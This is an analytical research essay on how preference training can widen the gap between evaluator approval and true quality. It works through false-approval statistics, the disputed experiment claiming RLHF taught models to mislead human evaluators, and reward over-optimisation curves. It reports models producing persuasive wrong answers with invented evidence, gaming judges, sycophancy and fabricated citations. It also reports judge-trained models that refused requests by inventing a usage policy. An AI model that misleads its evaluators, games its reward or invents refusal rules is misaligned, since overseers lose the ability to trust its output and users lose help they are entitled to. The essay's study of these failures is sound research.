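Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. Evaluators approve 70% of the right answers (350) and 40% of the wrong ones (200). After preference training, the model answers 520 correctly, and evaluators approve 75% of the right answers (390) and 60% of the 480 wrong ones (288).

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct, p | 0.50 | 0.52 |
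| Right answers approved, t | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answers approved, f | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Approval | 0.55 | 0.678 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.158 |

The formula comes from medicine, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. There, t is the share of sick people who test positive, and f is the share of healthy people who test positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers.

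### Dividing up the change

In the example, approval rose by 12.8 points. Researchers can find how much each quantity contributed by multiplying its change by the average of its multiplier in the formula. False approval rose by 20 points and an average of 49% of the answers were wrong, so it contributed 9.8 points. Approval of right answers rose by 5 points and an average of 51% were right, so it contributed 2.55 points. The share of correct answers rose by 2 points, and turning a wrong answer into a right one adds t − f to approval, which averaged 0.225, so better answers contributed only 0.45 points.

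Rated quality rose by 12.8 points and true quality rose by 2, so the gap grew by 10.8. The contributions are averaged because they depend on the order of the changes. Changing f first adds 10 points, while changing it last adds 9.6.

This breakdown shows that most of the growth in the gap comes from evaluators approving more wrong answers, but not why they approved them.

### What the gap hides

If half of the outputs are right (p = 0.5) and evaluators approve 70% of the right ones (t = 0.7) and 30% of the wrong ones (f = 0.3), wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections cancel out. The gap is then zero, even though evaluators misjudge 30% of the outputs. The gap is also zero if they approve 40% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones, although they would do better in that case if they reversed every verdict.

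The gap can also change while the evaluators stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that it is zero when p equals f / (f + 1 − t). In their example, a judge that approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones overrates any model that is right less than 75% of the time and underrates any model that is right more often. For the evaluators in the table before training, the gap is zero when p is 57%. If training had raised p from 50% to 70% without changing t or f, the gap would have gone from 5 points to −9, and a developer might have concluded that the evaluators had become stricter. Harder tasks lower p, which raises the gap.

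Anyone who knows t and f can work backwards from approval to true quality:

p = (approval − f) / (t − f)

Measuring t and f only on the starting model and reusing them after training can give a wrong estimate of quality. In the example, the estimate would be (0.678 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.40), or about 93% correct, when the real figure is 52%. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that reuse is safe only if the evaluator's verdicts depend on nothing except whether an output is correct. Preference training breaks that condition if it changes what wrong outputs look like.

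Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but it appeared 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate in the raw approvals of two AI judges. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the mistake worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. The judges were much better at telling Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones (t − f was 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (0.09 and 0.18). The result shows that researchers need to measure t and f separately for every model they compare. It is not evidence about preference training, because the models come from different companies.

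### False approval on the same questions

A study should report f alongside the gap, because the gap can hide a lot. But f can rise just because training removed the obvious errors. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated f only on questions that both the starting and trained models got wrong.

To see the effect of this selection, suppose that both models got the same 400 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and that training fixed another 100 errors and introduced 80 new ones. Suppose also that evaluators approved 20 of the 100 errors that training fixed and 64 of the 80 new ones. Overall, f rises from 40% to 60%, as in the table, but on the 400 shared questions it rises from 45% to 56%.

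The 11-point rise is better evidence that errors became more convincing, because it compares the same questions. But it leaves out the new errors, which evaluators miss most often in this example. If training caused those errors, the 11-point rise understates the harm. The shared questions are also harder than average, since two models failed them, so 56% can't go into the approval formula. A study should publish both figures.

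The selection also depends on how training turned out. A copy trained on correct answers will probably fail fewer questions than a copy trained on preferences, so the set of questions that both the copy and the starting model got wrong would differ between the two copies. To compare several models fairly, researchers need the questions that all of them got wrong, and every added model makes that set smaller. Wen and colleagues kept their set large enough by oversampling questions that both models got wrong, then weighting the results to restore the natural proportions when they calculated approval and correctness.

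The two models may get the same question wrong in different ways. Two wrong programs, for example, may contain quite different bugs. But Wen and colleagues cut their reading questions to two options, so each question had only one wrong answer, and only the argument for it could change.

### When evaluators compare two outputs

Much preference data records only choices between two outputs, not approvals. For this data, the counterpart of f is how often evaluators choose the worse output. Among pairs with one right and one wrong answer, this is the share in which they choose the wrong one, or 1 − c.

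To study the effect of training, researchers can pair the two models' answers to each question, hide which model wrote which, and sort the results by who was right. With the same 1,000 questions, the results might look like this:

| Which model was right | Questions | Evaluators chose the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 420 | 273 |
| Neither | 400 | 260 |
| Only the trained model | 100 | 85 |
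| Only the starting model | 80 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 654 |

The trained model wins 65.4% of comparisons. It would have won 51% if evaluators had judged only by correctness and chosen at random when the answers were equally correct. Of the 14.4-point difference, 12.3 points come from pairs in which the answers were equally correct, where evaluators may have preferred clearer writing. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that evaluators were fooled.

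The last two rows are more informative. The worse answer won 51 of these 180 pairs, or 28%. The wrong answer won 45% of the time when it came from the trained model, compared with 15% when it came from the starting model. Some of that difference may come from the questions, which differ between the two rows. A stricter test would take the questions both models got wrong and, for each question, pair both wrong answers with the same verified correct one.

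Public arenas, websites where visitors vote for one of two anonymous answers, have far more data than any laboratory study. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, and cautions that such rankings do not directly measure factual accuracy. In *Search Arena* (2025), three experts agreed with visitors' votes on 68% of 100 samples, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers treated the votes as personal preferences rather than judgments of correctness, so the 68% is not a measurement of c.

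Researchers often cannot score arena votes against the truth, because most conversations have no right answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations, which found only 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained an error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes, so the less accurate answer sometimes wins, but two cases are too few to estimate how often.

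### Graded scores

If evaluators rate programs from 1 to 5 and true quality is the percentage of tests passed, subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Rescaling the ratings to 0–100 doesn't help, because nobody has established that a program rated 3 passes half the tests.

The simplest solution is to collect both scores on one scale, with the same instructions for what each grade means. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small models to score answers from 0 to 9 and used a stronger model's scores on the same scale as the standard of quality.

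Researchers can use the starting model's outputs to translate ratings into true quality. Suppose its programs rated 3 pass 50% of their tests on average, those rated 4 pass 70%, and those rated 5 pass 90%. After training, 10% of programs are rated 3, 30% are rated 4 and 60% are rated 5. If each rating still corresponded to the same pass rate, these programs would pass 80% of their tests on average (0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.6 × 90). If they actually pass 62%, ratings now overstate quality by 18 percentage points.

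This method sets the gap to zero before training, so it measures only the gap's growth. It tends to underestimate that growth when the model has really improved, because ratings are noisy and a program rated 4 is more likely to be good if it came from a generally good model than from a weak one.

Some studies avoid the problem by choosing a cut-off and counting every score above it as approval. In an experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of responses with the top rating of 5 rose to more than 80% after RLHF. On a test where the model acted as a shopping assistant, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common. Ratings rose as the answers became less honest, but the size of the gap can't be calculated from these figures because the frequency of misleading language isn't measured on the evaluators' scale. A cut-off also discards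 information, and once four-fifths of responses have the top rating, there is little room to see a further rise.

### The comparisons a causal claim needs

To show that evaluators' mistakes caused a rise in false approval, researchers need at least four models: the starting model and three copies, trained on ordinary evaluators' preferences, on true quality, and on the preferences of competent evaluators. Suppose the false approval rates are:

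| Model | False approval rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% |
| Trained on ordinary evaluators' preferences | 60% |
| Trained on true quality | 44% |
| Trained on competent evaluators' preferences | 49% |

Without the starting model for comparison, someone might blame training for the whole 60% approval rate on wrong answers, although evaluators already approved 40% of them before training. The starting model must be able to attempt the task in the required form, or its errors will be few or easy to spot for reasons unrelated to preferences.

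The copy trained on true quality shows how much of the rise any further training would have caused, which here is 4 of the 20 points. The remaining 16 points are D, the part due to preference training.

Unlike the preference-trained model's training signal, this copy's contains no mistakes and does not reward explaining an answer well. When Wen and colleagues trained a model only to choose the right option on reading questions, its explanations were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. Part of D could therefore come from rewarding good explanations, which any evaluator might do.

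Competent evaluators also reward good explanations, but they make fewer mistakes. If training on their preferences gives a rate of 49%, about 5 of the 16 points would have arisen even with competent evaluators. The other 11 depend on the ordinary evaluators' lower competence, and the widening version of the claim is about those 11.

The comparison is fair only if the three copies have the same starting model, training questions and training method, and end up at a similar KL distance from the starting model. The two that learn from preferences also need the same number of judgments. One group of new evaluators, as competent as the ordinary ones, should then judge unlabelled outputs from all four models. The evaluators should be new because the question is whether the errors would fool people of that competence in general, not just a few individuals whose habits the model has learned to exploit.

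The measure of true quality must also be independent of the competent evaluators. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the strong model that gave the final scores had also supplied the examples used to train the smaller judges. Models trained with the better judges, which reasoned before scoring, also got high scores from the strong model. They did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. Someone looking only at the final scores would wrongly conclude that better evaluators had solved the problem.

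### An experiment with all four models

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran a small experiment that includes a version of each model. The AI model Qwen3-4B answered school maths questions and then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou used direct preference optimisation to train it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and measured true quality on 1,319 test questions with a hidden check against the correct solutions.

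Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge approved rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In the run for which Zhou gives a full breakdown, the share of wrong answers the judge approved rose from 65.1% to 90.6%. The judge approved about 96% of right answers both before and after, so nearly all the growth in the gap came from the judge approving more wrong answers.

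Preference training widened the gap by about 23 points, from 51 to 74. This is a large effect, but smaller than the 74-point final gap that Zhou emphasises.

In the copy that Zhou rewarded for correct answers, the gap changed by less than one point and accuracy rose by three points. This is good evidence that the judge's approval, rather than the training method, caused the increase. To get a more competent evaluator, Zhou required the same model to commit to its own answer before using the answer it was judging. That cut false approval of wrong answers to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the model was only told to work the problem out again. When Zhou used this stricter judge for training, false approval stayed at zero. But that appears to be the stricter judge's rate, so it doesn't show whether the ordinary judge would have approved the same answers.

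False approval also rose among judges that had played no part in the training, from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. The errors had therefore become more convincing in general, at least to AI judges.

No people took part in the experiment. Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning with an unusual answer format, which is why it got only a fifth of the questions right. When the model could reason, on a related set of questions, it answered 84% correctly before training, and the gap after training was 8.6 points. The experiment clearly demonstrates the method, but its largest numbers come from the model with its reasoning suppressed.

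### Why a released model cannot stand in

A frontier model has usually learned from written examples, preference judgments and checkable rewards. If people approve more of its errors than of its predecessor's, the cause could be any of these, a larger network or new pretraining data. Developers also seldom release the model as it was before this training. Naboulsi (2026, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*) notes that the effect of training after pretraining cannot be separated from other differences between closed models.

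Some developers of open models publish a version from each stage of training. Naboulsi used 12 of these, from three model families, to study how often answers contained fabricated citations. On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% in the pretrained versions to 56.7% in the final ones. The steep rise came when the models learned to imitate written examples, before preference training, and the rate then levelled off. Someone who compared only the pretrained and final versions might wrongly blame preference training for the rise.

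The pretrained versions fabricated few citations partly because they cited little. One included a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version in its family. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be a form of reward hacking, but that proving this would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

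## A disputed experiment: models that learned to mislead their evaluators

Zhou's evaluators were all AI models. Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test with people and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They found that RLHF made people approve more of a model's answers without making the answers noticeably more accurate. In 2026 another team that had studied the code argued that faults in the training setup could explain much of this result.

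### How the experiment worked

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, the collection that Bowman and colleagues used, and the passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, a model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

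Both starting models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The team first trained them to imitate written examples, then used reinforcement learning. For the reading task, the team tried a task-specific reward model and a general one. The first learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions. The second learned from 38,716 choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, one of the public arenas.

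For programming, the team did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate one. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

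Wen and colleagues recruited 45 people to judge the reading answers and 20 to judge the programs, then dropped those who did badly in practice rounds, agreed blindly with the model or cheated. That left 35 readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and ten programmers, who had ten minutes for each program. The readers could see the passage, and the programmers could run the code and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts and did not reveal which model had written an answer. These evaluators were probably harder to fool than an ordinary crowd.

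### What happened to approval

In all three settings, approval rose and correctness barely changed.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

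Wrong verdicts include both approvals of wrong answers and rejections of right ones. If correctness did not change at all, the rise in wrongful approvals is half the sum of the rises in approval and in wrong verdicts, and the rise in wrongful rejections is half the difference. On that assumption, wrongful approvals in programming rose by about 14 points and wrongful rejections hardly changed. With the task-specific reading reward, wrongful approvals rose by about 11 points and wrongful rejections by about 5, and by the end evaluators were wrong more than half the time. More persuasive arguments would explain why these evaluators approved more wrong answers, but not why they also rejected more right ones.

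Each false approval rate comes from about 100 questions that both models got wrong. If one person judged each answer, each rise has a standard error of about 7 points. Rises of 18 to 24 points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between them could be.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible people had produced the effect. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The p-values were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, so the evidence from the ten programmers is the weakest. People did not make less effort with the trained models. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. These checks deal with differences between people and cannot show whether a second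 training run would have given the same result.

The team also trained copies of the model on true correctness and had people judge them on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approval rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the reward caused the difference in false approval for programming. The evidence is weaker for reading, because the copy's poor explanations left people unsure, and the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection. The copy could therefore have a low false approval rate even if readers did not realize that its answers were wrong.

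Wen and colleagues read the outputs and found that the trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong code was more likely to pass the evaluators' own simple tests. Nobody had instructed either model to deceive. The researchers considered this their main novelty, because earlier experiments had prompted or trained models to mislead, while theirs used "standard, innocuous practices".

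They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. Naboulsi cautiously interprets such a result as a detector failing to transfer from one task to another. Such a result does not show that the model has no internal sign of the fault.

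### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticize the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published in ICLR's blog post track. They had intended to extend the study to AI feedback. They reran the reading experiment with the original code and the general reward, and again the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of each trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that came with the original code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

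Chandna and colleagues found from the code that the model was given only the opening of each story. The code limited input to 482 tokens, although Llama 2, the starting model for the reading task, can take in up to 4,096. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that in about 86 to 88% of cases the shortened story did not contain enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so its estimate is unlikely to be far off.

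This puts a low limit on what training could achieve. If 14% of the questions are answerable and the model guesses between two options on the other 86%, even a perfect reader will get only 57% right (14 + 43). The starting model already got about 52%, so even a perfect reward could add only about five points of accuracy, unless the openings held useful hints about the remaining questions. It is therefore not surprising that correctness barely changed.

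The reward model received the question, the two answers and the trained model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper mentions none of this. That is slightly unfair, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, although that model received part of it, so few readers could have worked out what happened.

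The faults in the programming setting were milder. The code cut off the problem description in roughly 30 to 35% of cases and limited the model's output to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read.

### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward reading experiment, this time giving both the model and the reward model the whole story. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. Their appendix reports a larger rise during training, from 36% to 70%. The proxy reward rose as well, so they concluded that the reward hacking had disappeared.

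To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking. This fits badly with their statement that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information, because the information was still missing. The new model or the new instructions must have contributed, and they did not test those separately. The runs do clearly show that the large gain in accuracy depended on access to the story.

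The disappearance also depends on a narrow definition of reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues counted it only when the proxy reward rose and true quality fell. The broader definition used here also includes cases where a model gains reward while its accuracy stays near chance, and the run without full stories may have been one of them.

Besides fixing the faults, the corrected run changed the instructions, which now describe a checker that marks whether each quotation appears in the story. If the checker was running, the reward model had help spotting invented evidence, whereas the original evaluators had a long passage, three minutes and no such help. The run would then show the combined effect of a better evaluator and a repaired pipeline.

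Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they reran only one of the three settings, because each run took eight expensive processors about three days and they had an academic budget. They also acknowledge that they did no study with people. Their result refutes the idea that RLHF on these questions must leave accuracy flat, but without a human study it doesn't show whether the remaining errors became more convincing. A model whose accuracy improves from 49% to 72% could still fool people more often on the 28% it gets wrong.

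The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they argue that the experiment provides little evidence about how strongly the incentive acts in ordinary RLHF, and that its faults probably inflated the effect.

### The reply

The December 2025 version of the critique includes a reply by Wen and colleagues that the later ICLR version leaves out. They wrote that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They described the study as a "model organism", in which researchers deliberately give a model some fault to study it. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, so they still regarded the deception of people as unintended. They added that intention is a matter of degree.

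This defence is partly reasonable. A reward can have known weaknesses without anyone wanting the model to exploit them, and every RLHF system uses such a reward. But the defence gives up much of what made the study important. The paper had contrasted its methods with earlier work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". A reward model that isn't given the story is brittle in the same way, whether or not the researchers wanted it to be hacked.

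Wen and colleagues replied that a reward model without the story is a realistic imitation of real people, who have no time to check a long article for every answer. Their results partly supported this. When judging answers produced before training, their readers had the passage and still gave the wrong verdict more than 40% of the time, so a faithful imitation of them would have been a poor judge. But even a hurried reader can search the text for a quotation and sometimes find that it isn't there, which makes inventing evidence risky. The reward model didn't create that risk because it had no story to search.

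They also pointed out that common training software cuts off long texts, and that many companies cannot afford the computing power to avoid this. Few developers, though, would probably knowingly train a model on a set of questions when more than four-fifths were unanswerable, even if cutting off an occasional long prompt may well be common. Wen and colleagues do not appear to have published a fuller response or a corrected version of the human study.

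### What survives in each setting

The dispute is about why evaluators in all three settings approved more wrong answers from the trained models than from the starting models. Nobody has challenged those measurements, and Chandna and colleagues reproduced the training pattern before they changed anything.

The result for reading with the general reward has been weakened most, because a repaired version of the same experiment gave the opposite result for accuracy. The original therefore cannot show that ordinary preference training raises approval without raising quality. It does show that training a model against a reward that depends only on how an argument sounds can produce arguments that fool people who have the source in front of them. The arguments worked on both the people and the reward model, even though the two were judging from different information.

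Nobody has rerun the reading experiment with the task-specific reward, but there is little reason to trust it more. The reward model learned from people's verdicts without access to the story. Those people had not seen the full story either, though according to Chandna and colleagues they had other help that the reward model did not. The reward model could learn which arguments people tended to believe, but not how to check them. This setting also produced the odd rise in wrongful rejections. Its 24-point rise in false approval is not a sound estimate of what RLHF normally does.

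The programming result is the best supported. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, the reward came from running the programs, and the copy trained on full correctness improved. In the December version, Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the faults they found explained most of the effect in this setting. One could check this by comparing false approval on problems whose descriptions fitted within the limit with false approval on problems whose descriptions were cut off. If the 18-point rise is just as large on the complete problems, the shortened descriptions did not cause it.

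Even so, the programming result is narrower than it looks. The reward was a software rule, so strictly speaking the model was trained on a poor automatic check, not on preferences. The researchers had also built the rule to copy their evaluators' habit of relying on a few simple tests, so it is unsurprising that a model rewarded for passing such tests learned to satisfy those evaluators. The experiment shows that when a reward shares a weakness with the evaluators, training on it can distort the evaluators' verdicts. It does not show how often reward models trained on real preferences acquire such weaknesses.

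Later experiments suggest that false approval can also rise when evaluators have all the information they need. The maths questions in Zhou's study contained everything needed to answer them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models against fixed AI judges that had no answer key, and found no improvement in true accuracy. The trained models produced fluent, confident solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic slip. A competent judge could find both mistakes by working through the solution. These results make Wen and colleagues' explanation more plausible, but they come from AI judges and cannot replace a corrected study with human evaluators.

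### Separating lack of ability from lack of information

An experiment cannot test the breakdown claim if neither the model nor the reward model has the information that settles the question. The model cannot become more accurate and the reward cannot favour accurate answers, so training can only make the answers more convincing. Using the best possible readers as evaluators would not help if the reward model imitating them was not given the story.

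Missing information also allows a larger gap because, as Zhou shows, the gap can never exceed the share of wrong outputs. The limit is 50 points for a model guessing between two answers, but 28 for one that gets 72% right.

Researchers could instead give the story to the model and hide it from the evaluators. The model could then answer correctly, and the experiment would test how it responds to evaluators who lack information. The debate research that Wen and colleagues cited in their defence uses this setup. A test of evaluators' ability requires evaluators who still fail with full information, and a reward model that receives the same information and learns from their verdicts.

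The reading task in this experiment did neither. The readers mostly lacked time, because three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, and the reward model did not have the text. The programmers came closer to lacking ability, since they had the whole problem and could run the code. But they used more than nine of their ten minutes on average, and some might have found the bugs with another hour.

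Some simple checks before training would have revealed the problem. Researchers can give a strong model exactly the text that the trained model will receive and count how many questions it can answer. They can also test whether the reward model, given pairs of right and wrong answers, scores the right one higher more than half the time. If it doesn't, a failure to improve accuracy is weak evidence about people's judgment. They should also check the distribution of answers, because a model that picks B almost every time on two-option questions is probably not using the story.

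## How the gap changes as training continues

Wen and colleagues judged each model only before and after training, so their results can't show how quality changed in between. A model trained on an evaluator's judgments can improve for a while and then get worse, even if the evaluator and the questions stay the same. In that case, whether a study reports success or failure depends on when it stops training.

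### Why quality can rise and then fall

Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its reward:

new probability of y = π₀(y) × exp(λ × r(y)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This distribution is the ideal solution when training includes a KL penalty, and real training only approximates it. λ is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty, so a larger λ means harder training.

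If λ increases slightly, each answer's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between the answer's reward and the current average reward. Answers with above-average rewards become more common, and the rest become rarer. Multiplying each of these changes by the answer's true quality and adding them up gives:

rate of change of average true quality = covariance of true quality and reward among the model's current answers

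The covariance is positive if answers with high rewards tend to be better than the others, and negative if they tend to be worse. Quality peaks where the covariance falls to zero. The same calculation for the reward gives its variance, which is never negative, so the average reward keeps rising before and after quality peaks.

The covariance changes during training because the model's answers change. In the earlier example of persuasive errors, half of the starting model's answers are right and get a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the wrong answers get a reward of 0, and the remaining wrong answers, which are persuasive, get a reward of 3.

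| λ | Right answers | Persuasive wrong answers | Average reward | How often evaluators pick the right answer in a mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.65 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 15% | 1.00 | 53% |
| 1 | 48% | 36% | 1.55 | 31% |
| 2 | 15% | 83% | 2.64 | 13% |

At first, training mostly replaces unpersuasive wrong answers with right ones. But persuasive wrong answers multiply even faster than right ones. When λ reaches about 0.5, the remaining wrong answers have an average reward of 1, the same as the right ones. The covariance is then zero, and further training lowers quality.

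Although these evaluators' preferences never changed, their competence on the model's current answers fell from 67% to 53% by the peak, and then far below 50%. Measuring evaluator competence before training therefore does not show how long an improvement will last. If training continued indefinitely, the model would give only the highest-reward answers, so its final quality would depend only on whether the evaluators' favourite answers were right.

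*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proposes using a rise in proxy performance alongside a fall in independently measured performance as a practical sign of over-optimisation. In the example, this happens only after λ passes 0.5. The sign does not detect every exploit, since a model may exploit its evaluator from the beginning, or gain reward while its true quality stays flat, as in Zhou's experiment. A growing gap cannot replace this sign, because the gap can also grow while quality is still improving.

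Quality can start to rise again after it has peaked and fallen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) states a theorem that, under conditions it describes as very general, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, at a "hacking threshold". This result requires some condition on the rewards. If one in a trillion of the starting model's answers were right and had a reward of 10, quality in the example would rise, fall, and start to rise again when λ was about 3. Quality is guaranteed to have only one peak if the average quality of answers with a given reward first rises and then falls as that reward increases.

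### When to stop, and whether to start

The formula for wrong answers from Shapira and colleagues, introduced with the reversal version, is a special case of a more general result in their analysis of sycophancy. It concerns the average of any behaviour g, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the trained model, this equals the average of g × exp(λr) over the starting model's answers, divided by Z. Since Z is itself the average of exp(λr), subtracting the original average of g gives:

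total change in g = covariance of g and exp(λr) among the starting model's answers / Z

This is the total change since training began, while the earlier covariance is the slope at the current point. For very small λ they lead to the same conclusion, because exp(λr) is close to 1 + λr. Wrong answers become more common at first if their average reward is higher than right answers' average reward. In the example, wrong answers start with an average reward of 0.3 and right answers with 1, so the first steps of training help. Evaluator competence does not determine whether they help. If the persuasive errors had a reward of 11 instead of 3, evaluators would still pick the right answer in 66% of mixed pairs, but wrong answers would have an average reward of 1.1, and training would lower quality from the start.

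Developers need the slope to decide when to stop training, and the total change to decide whether training was worthwhile. In the example, the slope becomes negative when λ is about 0.5, but the share of right answers stays above its original 50% until λ is about 0.93. Between those values, more training makes the model worse, but it is still better than it was at the start. The reversal version predicts a fall below the starting level, so a decline from the peak is not enough to support it.

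The peak also depends on the method. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues proved that the total change in g is then n times the covariance of g with Uⁿ⁻¹, where U is the share of the starting model's answers whose reward is no higher. Only the order of the rewards matters, so a persuasive error is no more likely to be picked with a reward of 3 than with 1.1. In the example, with the same evaluators and starting model, the share of right answers peaks at 77% with four answers, compared with 55% at the other peak, and falls to 36% with 20.

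A fixed reward can also improve a model on some prompts while making it worse on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a false answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average reward. As the researchers increased n in best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The average over all prompts could therefore improve while many prompts got worse.

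This is good evidence that the starting covariance predicts the direction of change, though it involved selecting among answers rather than training a model. The model also wrote the 128 replies under instructions to agree or to correct, and its natural replies might have had different rewards. The researchers conjecture that evaluators favour agreement most when they judge answers to their own prompts, as visitors to public arenas do, because they may share the misconception.

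### The curves that researchers fitted in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human evaluators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, because enough human judgments would have been too expensive, and treated this "gold" model's scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimised a language model against each of them.

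They wrote d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and R for the gain in gold score. These formulas fitted their results:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α is how much the gold score initially gains per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that benefit disappears. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.

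The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so log d must equal α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain there is βd. With α at 1, two values of β give these peaks:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: d at the peak | 1.00 | 1.25 |
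| Best-of-n: KL distance | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Best-of-n: gain in gold score | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning: d at the peak | 2.72 | 4.48 |
| Reinforcement learning: KL distance | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning: gain in gold score | 1.36 | 1.79 |

Reducing β by a fifth increases the d at which best-of-n peaks by only a quarter, but it nearly triples the KL distance at which reinforcement learning peaks. A small error in estimating β can therefore cause a large error in predicting how much training is safe.

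The formulas also give the distance at which quality would fall back to its starting level. This is d = α/β for best-of-n sampling, twice the distance at the peak, and d = exp(α/β) for reinforcement learning, about 2.7 times the distance at the peak. A defender of the reversal version could use such an estimate to specify k′, the amount of training beyond which the model should be worse than when it started.

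Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it by predicting results for n up to 60,000. They acknowledge that their reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits methods like direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's choices as a proxy for true quality. But a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The evidence that true quality peaks is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular curve after the peak.

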